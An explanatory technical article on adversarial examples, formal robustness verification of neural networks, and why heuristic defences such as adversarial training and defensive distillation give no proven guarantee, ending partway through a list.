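# Certifying the local robustness of neural networks with abstract interpretation, and why heuristic defences cannot guarantee it

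## What does it mean for a network to be locally robust, and what would prove it?

Robustness certification is the study of how to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a trained neural network's decision. It grew out of the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can flip the label a network gives to an image. Its methods come largely from formal verification, which uses logic and mathematics to prove that programs behave as they should.

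Verification of ordinary programs often aims to prove full correctness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains that this aim is unrealistic for neural networks because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, which is why people train networks for the task. Robustness is a more modest property that can be defined mathematically. A network is locally robust at a given image if it assigns the same label to every version of that image in which no pixel changes by more than a set limit.

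### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a class. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the list holds the 784 brightness values of a 28 × 28 image, scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the classes are the ten digits. A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. It then applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

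*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), the paper behind the first sound verifier for convolutional networks, works through a layer with two neurons and the input (2, 3, 1). The first neuron has weights (1, 0, 2) and bias −1, so its affine part is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Its ReLU is active and outputs the 3 unchanged. The second neuron has weights (1, −1, 0) and no bias, so its affine part is 2 − 3 = −1. Its ReLU is inactive and outputs 0. A convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights across the image, is also an affine map followed by ReLUs. Its matrix repeats the same few weights many times and is zero elsewhere. The last layer usually has no ReLU. It produces one score per class, and the network's label is the class with the highest score.

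Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network can do well on unseen images and still misclassify near-copies of them. They held the trained network fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found an altered image that people could hardly tell from the original. They called these images adversarial examples. In one set of photographs altered this way, the network labelled every picture an ostrich.

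Random noise does far less harm than changes found by search. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to images of digits with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the range from black to white. The digits became almost unreadable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes found by search brought accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the weakness mainly to the networks' linearity. To see how linearity could cause it, suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and every weight has size 0.1. If each pixel moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.28. If each pixel instead moves by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the score, the effects add up and the score rises by 7.84. Goodfellow and colleagues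 used the same reasoning to develop a fast method for making adversarial examples.

### The property, stated exactly

Take a network whose score for class j on input x is s_j(x), and an input x with label L. Choose a set R(x) of perturbed versions of x, the robustness region. The network is locally robust on R(x) if

s_L(x′) > s_j(x′) for every x′ in R(x) and every class j other than L.

An adversarial example is then any x′ in the region for which some other class scores at least as high as the correct one. It helps to fold all the comparisons into a single quantity, the margin:

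m(x′) = s_L(x′) − (the largest s_j(x′) among the other classes).

The network is locally robust on R(x) exactly when the smallest margin over the region is positive. Proving robustness therefore requires only a positive lower bound on the smallest margin, not its exact value. For example, if the true minimum is 2.1 and a verifier can prove only that it is at least 0.3, that is enough to show that the network is robust on R(x). If the verifier could prove only a lower bound of −0.4, the question would remain open, even though the network is just as robust.

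Authors differ slightly on what L should be. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, ask whether x′ gets the same label as x, while Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ask whether it gets the true label. The two tests are equivalent when the network classifies x correctly. But a network that labels a 4 and every x′ near it as a 9 passes the first test and fails the second. The accuracy figures below therefore count only images x that the network labels correctly.

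The most common region is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which is the set of all images x′ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, each pixel can independently get brighter or darker by up to a tenth of the brightness range. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.

Gehr and colleagues ran many of their experiments on a different region, meant to model changes in lighting. Each pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may brighten independently to any value up to 1, and the rest stay fixed. For a three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the first pixel stays at 0.6, the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1].

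Local robustness depends on the input and the size of the region as well as on the network. Katz and colleagues tested one of the small networks built as a prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Around one input, their verifier, Reluplex, found an adversarial example at radius 0.05 and proved that none existed at radius 0.025. Around three of the other four inputs, it proved robustness out to 0.1, the largest radius they tried. The proofs took much longer as the region grew. For one of those three inputs, the proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

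### A failed search and a proof

One way to gather evidence about a region is to attack it, which means searching it for an adversarial example. The best-known attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the input step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust in that region, because anyone can feed it the altered image and see the wrong label. If the attack fails, we know only that none of the points it visited was an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, and a more sophisticated search can miss them too.

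More testing does not prove that a network is robust. Earlier work to certify ACAS Xu had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judged these insufficient to prove that a network defined on a continuum of inputs has no faulty behaviour.

A proof has to cover every input in the region, and there are far too many to check one at a time. Gehr and colleagues count the possible perturbed images for a single image of the digit 8 under brightening with δ = 0.085. Only 84 pixels are bright enough to change, but with each brightness stored as a 64-bit number, there are more than 10^1154 different perturbed images. A machine testing a billion billion images every second for the present age of the universe would check fewer than 10^36. A usable proof therefore has to handle the whole region at once. AI2 does this by abstract interpretation, a technique for running a computation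 on whole sets of values.

### Three accuracies

Attacks and verifiers each yield a percentage of test images, but the percentages mean different things. Suppose a network labels 95 of 100 test images correctly. An attack finds adversarial examples for 15 of the 95 and fails on the other 80. A verifier then proves local robustness for 62 of those 80 and is inconclusive on the other 18.

The empirical robust accuracy is 80%, the share of images that the network labels correctly and the attack could not break. The certified accuracy is 62%, the share that it labels correctly with a proof of robustness. The true robust accuracy, the share that really is correct and locally robust, must lie between the two. It cannot exceed 80%, because the attack has shown the other images to be vulnerable or wrong from the start, and it cannot fall below 62%, because those images have proofs. In general:

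certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

A stronger attack can only lower the right-hand figure, and a better verifier can only raise the left-hand one. For each of the 18 images in between, either the attack missed an adversarial example or the verifier failed to prove robustness, and the two figures don't show which.

For some small MNIST networks the middle figure is available. Tjeng and colleagues built a verifier that could settle every test image for these networks, and compared the exact result with PGD and with the best bounds that earlier verifiers had proved. Their figures, converted here from error rates to accuracies, include these two cases:

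| Network and radius | Certified, earlier verifiers | True | Empirical, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 200 neurons, ε = 0.1 | 84.59% | 90.26% | 90.97% |
| Small convolutional network, ε = 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

In the first case, PGD was nearly right and most of the error came from the earlier proof method. In the second, both were off by around ten points or more, and for almost one test image in ten, an adversarial example existed that PGD failed to find. Telling the two cases apart required the exact figure.

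### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can prove local robustness, find a counterexample or return an inconclusive result. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0, respectively.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a region robust when the region contains an adversarial example. Soundness guarantees that certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It doesn't make a verifier useful by itself, since a program that always returned "inconclusive" would also be sound. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) point out that some tools are sound only for idealised arithmetic on real numbers, and that tools should make such limits explicit.

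A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with a proof or a counterexample. AI2 is sound but incomplete. It reasons about a set that contains every output the network can produce on the region and perhaps others, so the set may include a wrong label that no real input would produce. Urban and Miné call this a false alarm. Reluplex and the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues are complete in principle, though under a time limit a complete verifier also leaves some questions open. Tjeng and colleagues note that it can still answer more of them if given more time.

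### Why exact answers are expensive

No known complete method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues stated that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfying given linear constraints leads to an output satisfying others. This includes deciding whether a box-shaped region contains an adversarial example. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and no known method solves all instances of any of them in time polynomial in their size.

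The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". Give every variable an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − x negates a variable, and a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

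which is 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. Add up the outputs of n clauses, and the sum reaches n only when the assignment satisfies all of them. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the sum can reach n would quickly solve 3-SAT.

The original proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps. Network inputs can be fractions, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that the extra neurons meant to force them towards 0 or 1 did not do so. Sälzer and Lange instead used the expression ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which on the interval from 0 to 1 equals zero only at the two ends. The original proof also used the offending input as the short certificate, without showing that it could be written with few digits. Sälzer and Lange used the list of active and inactive ReLUs instead, and the expanded version of their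 paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplied the missing bound on the number of digits. The theorem is still true, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

Deciding whether a region contains an adversarial example is NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) states that the opposite problem, deciding whether every input in the region is safe, is coNP-complete. One adversarial example is enough to prove that a network is not robust, but if NP and coNP differ, as is generally assumed, some robust regions have no comparably short proof of robustness.

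Many ReLUs have an input that keeps the same sign throughout a given region, so they act as linear functions there. The difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, whose input can take either sign within the region. Fixing each unstable ReLU as active or inactive gives a case in which the whole network is affine. Finding the smallest margin in that case takes at most one linear program per rival class, each solvable in polynomial time. But each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so k of them give up to 2^k cases.

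That is the worst case, and actual verifiers often do much better. The two-hidden-layer network in the table above has 400 ReLUs, of which about 55 were unstable for a typical test image. That gives 2^55, or about 3.6 × 10^16, cases, yet Tjeng and colleagues needed under four seconds per image on average because their solver could discard most cases without examining them. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, adding small random noise to every weight does not remove the worst-case difficulty, so the difficulty does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

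Complete verifiers have improved considerably, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that they often still cannot verify challenging properties with a reasonable amount of computation. An incomplete verifier such as AI2 avoids doubling the number of cases by enclosing them in one larger shape, but it may reach no verdict on a region that is robust.

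## Why does adversarial training give no guarantee?

Adversarial training defends a network against adversarial examples by training on them. An attack perturbs the training images while the network is learning, and the network learns to classify the perturbed images correctly. This is a heuristic defence because people judge it by attacking the finished network, without proving that no adversarial examples remain. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed the version that became standard. They hoped it would lead to networks with guaranteed robustness. The quantity they set out to minimise would supply a guarantee if training could compute it.

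### The min-max objective

Training adjusts θ, the network's weights and biases, to make a loss small. The softmax function converts a classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, ℓ = −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. It is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues placed a maximisation inside the average:

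minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E [ max ℓ(θ, x′, L) over all x′ in R(x) ].

Here E is the average over images x and their correct labels L, drawn from the data distribution. The inner maximum is the highest loss in the robustness region, which an attacker tries to reach. The defender carries out the outer minimisation.

If the inner maximum at some image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half at every point of the region. No other class can match it, so the network is locally robust there. A proved upper bound below ln 2 is enough to establish this, just as a proved bound is enough for the margin.

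### FGSM, PGD and the training loop

Computing the inner maximum exactly is too slow to repeat for every image at every step of training, so the defender approximates it with an attack. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the fast method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, L)).

The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this single step would maximize it over the ℓ∞ ball.

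PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xᵗ, L)) ).

The number α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point of the region. For the ℓ∞ ball, it does this separately for each pixel. With ε = 0.3, a pixel that began at 0.5 may range from 0.2 to 0.8, so if a step takes it to 0.805, Π resets it to 0.8. The attacker can also restart PGD from several random points and keep the worst result.

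The training loop then runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its region and run PGD from there, with θ fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed images.
4. Change θ by a small step against that gradient, and return to step 1 with the next batch.

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. For a small MNIST network, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports that an epoch takes 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps.

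Mądry and colleagues used FGSM to train a large network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network scored 90.3% on clean images and 95.1% against FGSM, but PGD's extra steps reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. It had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces.

### The case for PGD

A network can pass one attack and fail completely against a stronger one, so relying on PGD needs justification. The loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, and a gradient method could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 10⁵ random starting points in a region around each of a handful of test images and recording the loss at which each run levelled off. For each image, these losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the region, so the runs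 were not all reaching the same one.

From this they conjectured that PGD is a universal first-order adversary, meaning that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand every such attack. They compared this to modern cryptography, which is designed to be secure only against adversaries with limited computing time. Nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses gradients, so a defence against gradient attacks would cover many attacks used in practice. They also conceded that their experiments do "not preclude the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value."

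Their results were a large advance in 2017, although later attacks lowered some of the figures. On MNIST they used ε = 0.3 and trained against 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. An ordinary network with the same architecture fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM, while the adversarially trained one kept most of its accuracy:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
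| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the best network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD attack used in training, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

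Each increase in search effort lowered the MNIST figure, which fell from 93.2% to 89.3% overall. So for roughly four test images in a hundred, a longer search found an adversarial example that the 40-step attack had missed. The table does not show where the decline would stop.

### A lower bound in place of an upper one

PGD returns a point in the region, and the loss at that point cannot exceed the maximum over the region. PGD therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum loss, while a guarantee needs an upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues describe adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing that bound does not prove that the worst-case loss has fallen too.

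Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact figure for the network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. That network had been trained with PGD, yet PGD still missed an adversarial example for 71 of the 10,000 test images. Across their networks, PGD missed adversarial examples most often when the closest one lay near the edge of the region.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, identified a separate problem. Even if PGD always found the point with the highest cross-entropy loss, the network might classify that point correctly. For example, there may be ten classes and two points the attacker can reach. At A, the correct class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The network is right, and the loss is −ln 0.11 ≈ 2.21. At B, the correct class has 0.49 and one rival has 0.51. The network is wrong,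 but the loss is −ln 0.49 ≈ 0.71. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore picks A and misses the error at B.

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximise, separately for each wrong class, the amount by which its score exceeds the correct class's score. They prove that the largest such excess is positive exactly when an error exists. This removes the mismatch between the loss and the error, but the attacker still has to search an irregular function with gradients, which yields only a lower bound on the largest excess. The mismatch seems to have made little difference in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Their MNIST network was 94.0% accurate against 40-step PGD on a loss built from the gap between scores, compared with 93.2% under cross-entropy.

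### An error that gradients cannot reach

A small invented example shows how a search can fail completely. Let a network have a single input x, let the region be the interval [−1, 1] around 0, and let the margin be

m(x) = 1 − 30·ReLU(x − 0.25) + 60·ReLU(x − 0.30) − 30·ReLU(x − 0.35).

Up to x = 0.25, every ReLU is inactive and the margin is 1. Between 0.25 and 0.30, the margin falls with slope −30 and reaches 1 − 30 × 0.05 = −0.5, so the network misclassifies x = 0.30. The margin then rises with slope 30 until x = 0.35, after which it stays at 1 because the slopes of the three ReLU terms cancel.

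Outside the interval from 0.25 to 0.35 the margin is flat, so the gradient is zero and neither FGSM nor PGD moves. An attack that starts at the clean input x = 0 stays there. PGD from a random start finds the error only if it starts inside the dip. The dip has length 0.1 and the search interval has length 2, so the chance of finding the error is 5% even with suitably small steps. Twenty restarts all miss with probability 0.95²⁰, about 36%, and it takes 90 restarts to bring that below 1%.

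An exact method can find the minimum here by checking only x = −1, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 1, because a function made of straight pieces takes its smallest value at an end or a bend.

With more inputs, random restarts quickly become hopeless. Let b(x) = (1 − m(x))/1.5, a bump that is zero outside the dip and reaches 1 at x = 0.30. Give the network ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the margin

1 − 1.5·ReLU(b(x₁) + … + b(x₁₀) − 9).

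This margin also falls to −0.5, when all ten inputs equal 0.30. But it is flat unless all ten lie between 0.25 and 0.35, and a random start satisfies that with probability 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. If PGD started from 10⁵ random points, every run would almost certainly end with a margin of exactly 1. The final values would be concentrated, as in the experiment behind the universality conjecture, even though the network has an adversarial example.

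Trained networks are not built to hide errors in this way, and PGD misses fewer errors in them. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) traces some of these misses to two features of the loss. The loss can be so close to zero that it provides no usable gradient, and it has kinks where the gradient changes abruptly. On networks trained to be provably robust, correcting for such effects changed the empirical robust accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points. For one CIFAR-10 network, the corrected figure was within 0.46 points of the proved lower bound. These results are reassuring about those networks, but only because there is a proved bound to compare them with.

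### Danskin's theorem and the training step

The outer minimisation also has a gap. In steps 3 and 4 of the loop, the trainer computes a gradient at one perturbed image and moves θ against it, assuming that this lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with Danskin's theorem, which concerns functions of the form φ(θ) = max g(θ, δ), where the maximum runs over all allowed δ. If g varies smoothly with θ and exactly one δ attains the maximum, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of g at that δ. If several attain it, the slope of φ in a given direction is the largest slope of g in that direction among those δ.

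Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their setting does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because ReLUs make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. They argued that training will practically never reach a point where the loss is not differentiable, and that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller part of the region, so a training step still reduces the worst-case loss there. The second argument provides no guarantee for the whole region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that adversarial training works well in practice against the kind of perturbation it uses.

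The justification also contains an error. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that, for any maximiser δ, moving against the gradient at δ lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. One of them, Cevher, presents a single-parameter version in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives zero, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a step of size η against it leads to θ = −η. The worst-case loss rises from 0 to η, however small the step. Mądry and colleagues had shown that φ rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite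 direction, but at θ = 0 it rises in both directions.

In a network, this means that correcting one adversarial example can make another worse. The counterexample relies on an exact tie between maximisers, but a step of ordinary size can have the same effect when there is a near-tie. Near-ties appear to be common. In measurements shown in Cevher's slides, PGD runs from different starting points ended at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had found. These similar losses make PGD look like a reliable attack, but they also weaken the argument for the training step.

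Latorre and colleagues proposed combining the gradients at several adversarial examples into one direction. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster early in training. But they report that the usual PGD training still does better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common rescaling of the values inside a network), and that current theory cannot explain why.

Other theoretical results concern the loop as a whole, and they are mixed. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that when attacker and defender take turns playing their best response, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model where a robust solution exists. *AT-Field* (2026) argues that training samples in different batches can pull the network round in cycles, so that even the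 training loss need not converge. However, Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proved bounds on how many iterations adversarial training needs for two-layer networks of any width. Their attack uses a modified loss, and their proof assumes that a linear boundary can separate the classes, which is a strong assumption for photographs. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily, which is consistent with these theoretical results but does not follow from them in general.

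### From training images to a new image

Even with an exact inner maximum and a flawless training step, ρ(θ) would still be an average. An average loss of 0.05 over the 60,000 MNIST training images is compatible with a loss of 10 on 300 of them and zero on the rest. Only an average of almost exactly zero would rule out such failures.

A low loss around the training images also doesn't guarantee robustness around an image the network has never seen, which has its own robustness region. Adversarial training has a known failure of this kind, called robust overfitting. As training continues, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on the test images. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between loss and error, and report that it disappeared in their CIFAR-10 experiments when the attack targeted the margin instead of the loss. Even without robust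 overfitting, adversarial training would give no guarantee for the inputs the network receives after deployment, because it doesn't check them.

### Checking the defence with an exact verifier

None of this shows that the defence fails. Finding out what it achieves requires measuring the trained network without relying on attacks. Gehr and colleagues did this with AI2. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did it with Reluplex, the complete verifier introduced above, in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017).

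Carlini and colleagues measured how far an image has to change before the network gives it a particular wrong label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls the smallest change that causes an error the minimal perturbation, and its size serves as a measure of robustness at that image. An attack can only overestimate this distance, because a closer adversarial example may exist. Carlini and colleagues started with the distance found by a strong gradient attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack. They then used Reluplex to check whether any adversarial example existed at half that distance, and kept halving the remaining interval until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

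The method limited them to a very small MNIST network, with three layers of 24 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy. They trained one copy normally and one with the method of Mądry and colleagues. Ten test images with nine wrong labels each gave 90 cases per network. For changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of them on the normal network and 81 on the hardened one. The two networks had 35 finished cases in common:

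| 35 comparable cases | Mean distance found by the attack | Mean true minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.165 |

The true minimum distance rose by a factor of 4.2, so on average the defence worked. The attack's results alone could not have established this, because the distance it found could also have risen from 0.042 to 0.18 if gradients had simply become a worse guide to the network's errors. The proved minima show that nearly all of the rise was real, at least on these cases. The true minimum was about 12% below the attack's distance on the normal network and 11% below it on the hardened one, so Carlini and colleagues found no sign that the training had merely fitted the network to one attack. They took the result as support for the universality conjecture.

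The factor of 4.2 may somewhat overstate the improvement, since Reluplex finished mainly on cases where the normal network had a close adversarial example. Across all 90 cases, using the closest example found before time ran out, the average distances are 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3. These averages include distances that Reluplex did not prove minimal.

Although adversarial training helped on average, in 7 of the 35 cases it brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by a mean of 12.8%. Each case pairs an image with one target label, so another label may still have been the easier target for that image. Still, a defence that helps on average can weaken the network against particular errors, and a user who has only the average cannot tell which ones.

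The attack was also much less accurate on some images than on average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance, and for one digit 9 on the hardened network the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target label. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended at a worse local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly towards the best known example, the attack found it, but random first moves did not help much. Errors this large can make an image that is not robust pass a test at a fixed radius. If the nearest adversarial example is at 0.165 and the attack finds nothing closer than 0.18, the image passes at ε = 0.17 even though it is not robust.

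Carlini and colleagues could not explain why Reluplex finished more often on the hardened network. They found no significant difference in how often its ReLUs switched between active and inactive. Despite this advantage over normally trained networks, adversarially trained networks are still not easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with the same 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. Their verifier took about 136 seconds per image on the one trained with PGD and 3.5 seconds on the one trained to minimise a proved bound. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* includes an MNIST network, also trained with PGD, that kept 98.66% accuracy at ε = 0.1 against 200 PGD steps with ten restarts. An exact solver could not prove any useful lower bound on its true robust accuracy within the time limits.

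## How did heuristic defences fare against later attacks?

Exact verifiers could check only small networks, so researchers judged most heuristic defences by attacking them. From 2016 onwards, several teams retested published defences with better attacks. Many of the defences failed, while adversarially trained networks lost only a few percentage points of accuracy. The teams mostly assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and how the defence works, because the defenders had claimed robustness against such an attacker.

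### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same shape. The first learns from the ordinary labels, with a softmax that divides every score by a constant T, called the temperature. The second learns to reproduce the first network's probabilities, also at temperature T. After training, the second network runs at T = 1. In the original tests on MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time against networks trained at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

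*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced much of this success to rounding. A network trained at T = 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual. The absolute values of the scores added up to an average of 5.8 on the ordinary network and 482 on the distilled one.

Suppose an ordinary network with two classes gives the correct class a score 5 higher than the other. The other class then has a probability of about 0.0067, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying both scores by 100 increases the lead to 500 and reduces that probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds this to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero and an attack that follows it cannot move. The network still has all the same adversarial examples, because the multiplication never changes which score is higher.

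Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation by making three small changes to a standard attack, including shrinking the scores before the softmax (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). The modified attack made the network give 96.4% of MNIST images a wrong label chosen in advance, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later attacks succeeded on every image they tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, these attacks needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.18 with distillation and 0.16 without it.

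FGSM kept failing even after Carlini and Wagner had shrunk the scores, and they could not explain why. An attack's failure is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because it can fail for reasons that even the people studying it do not understand.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defence left attackers without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They distinguished three kinds of obfuscation:

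- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, or because its arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel into a row of bits, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes no bits, which makes the gradient zero.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next.
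- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it. The gradient is a product of many derivatives. A hundred factors of 0.8 multiply to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.25 to about 5 × 10⁹.

They overcame shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which evaluates the network, and a backward pass, which combines the derivatives of its parts. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that lacks a useful derivative with a similar function that has one.

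Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.47 becomes 0.5, and the derivative of the rounding is zero. On the backward pass, BPDA treats rounding as if it returned its input unchanged, so the derivative becomes 1. If the gradient at 0.5 indicates that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attacker moves the pixel to 0.48 and repeats the calculation. After a few more steps the pixel passes 0.55 and rounds to 0.6, which changes the classifier's input. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack may need more steps, but the attacker checks the final image on the real defended network, so any adversarial example found this way is genuine.

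With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding from 50% to 0% at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10. A second version, which added adversarial training, fell from 80% to 30%, well below the accuracy of Mądry's network, which used adversarial training without the encoding. The second version had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one. There was a sign of this weakness in its designers' own tests, where adversarial examples made on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%. Those examples did more damage than the designers' attack with full access to the defended network, although full access should make an attack at least as effective.

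Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random choices, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence randomly resized and padded photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection than CIFAR-10. Its designers had tested an attack on a small fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when success required the network to misclassify the same image ten times out of ten.

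The PixelDefend paper, which proposed "purifying" images before classifying them, had also dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA lowered the defence's accuracy from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN was the one defence broken only partially, with the attack succeeding just 45% of the time on MNIST.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for either, and Mądry's CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under their attacks.

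They also listed five signs that a defence may be obfuscating gradients:

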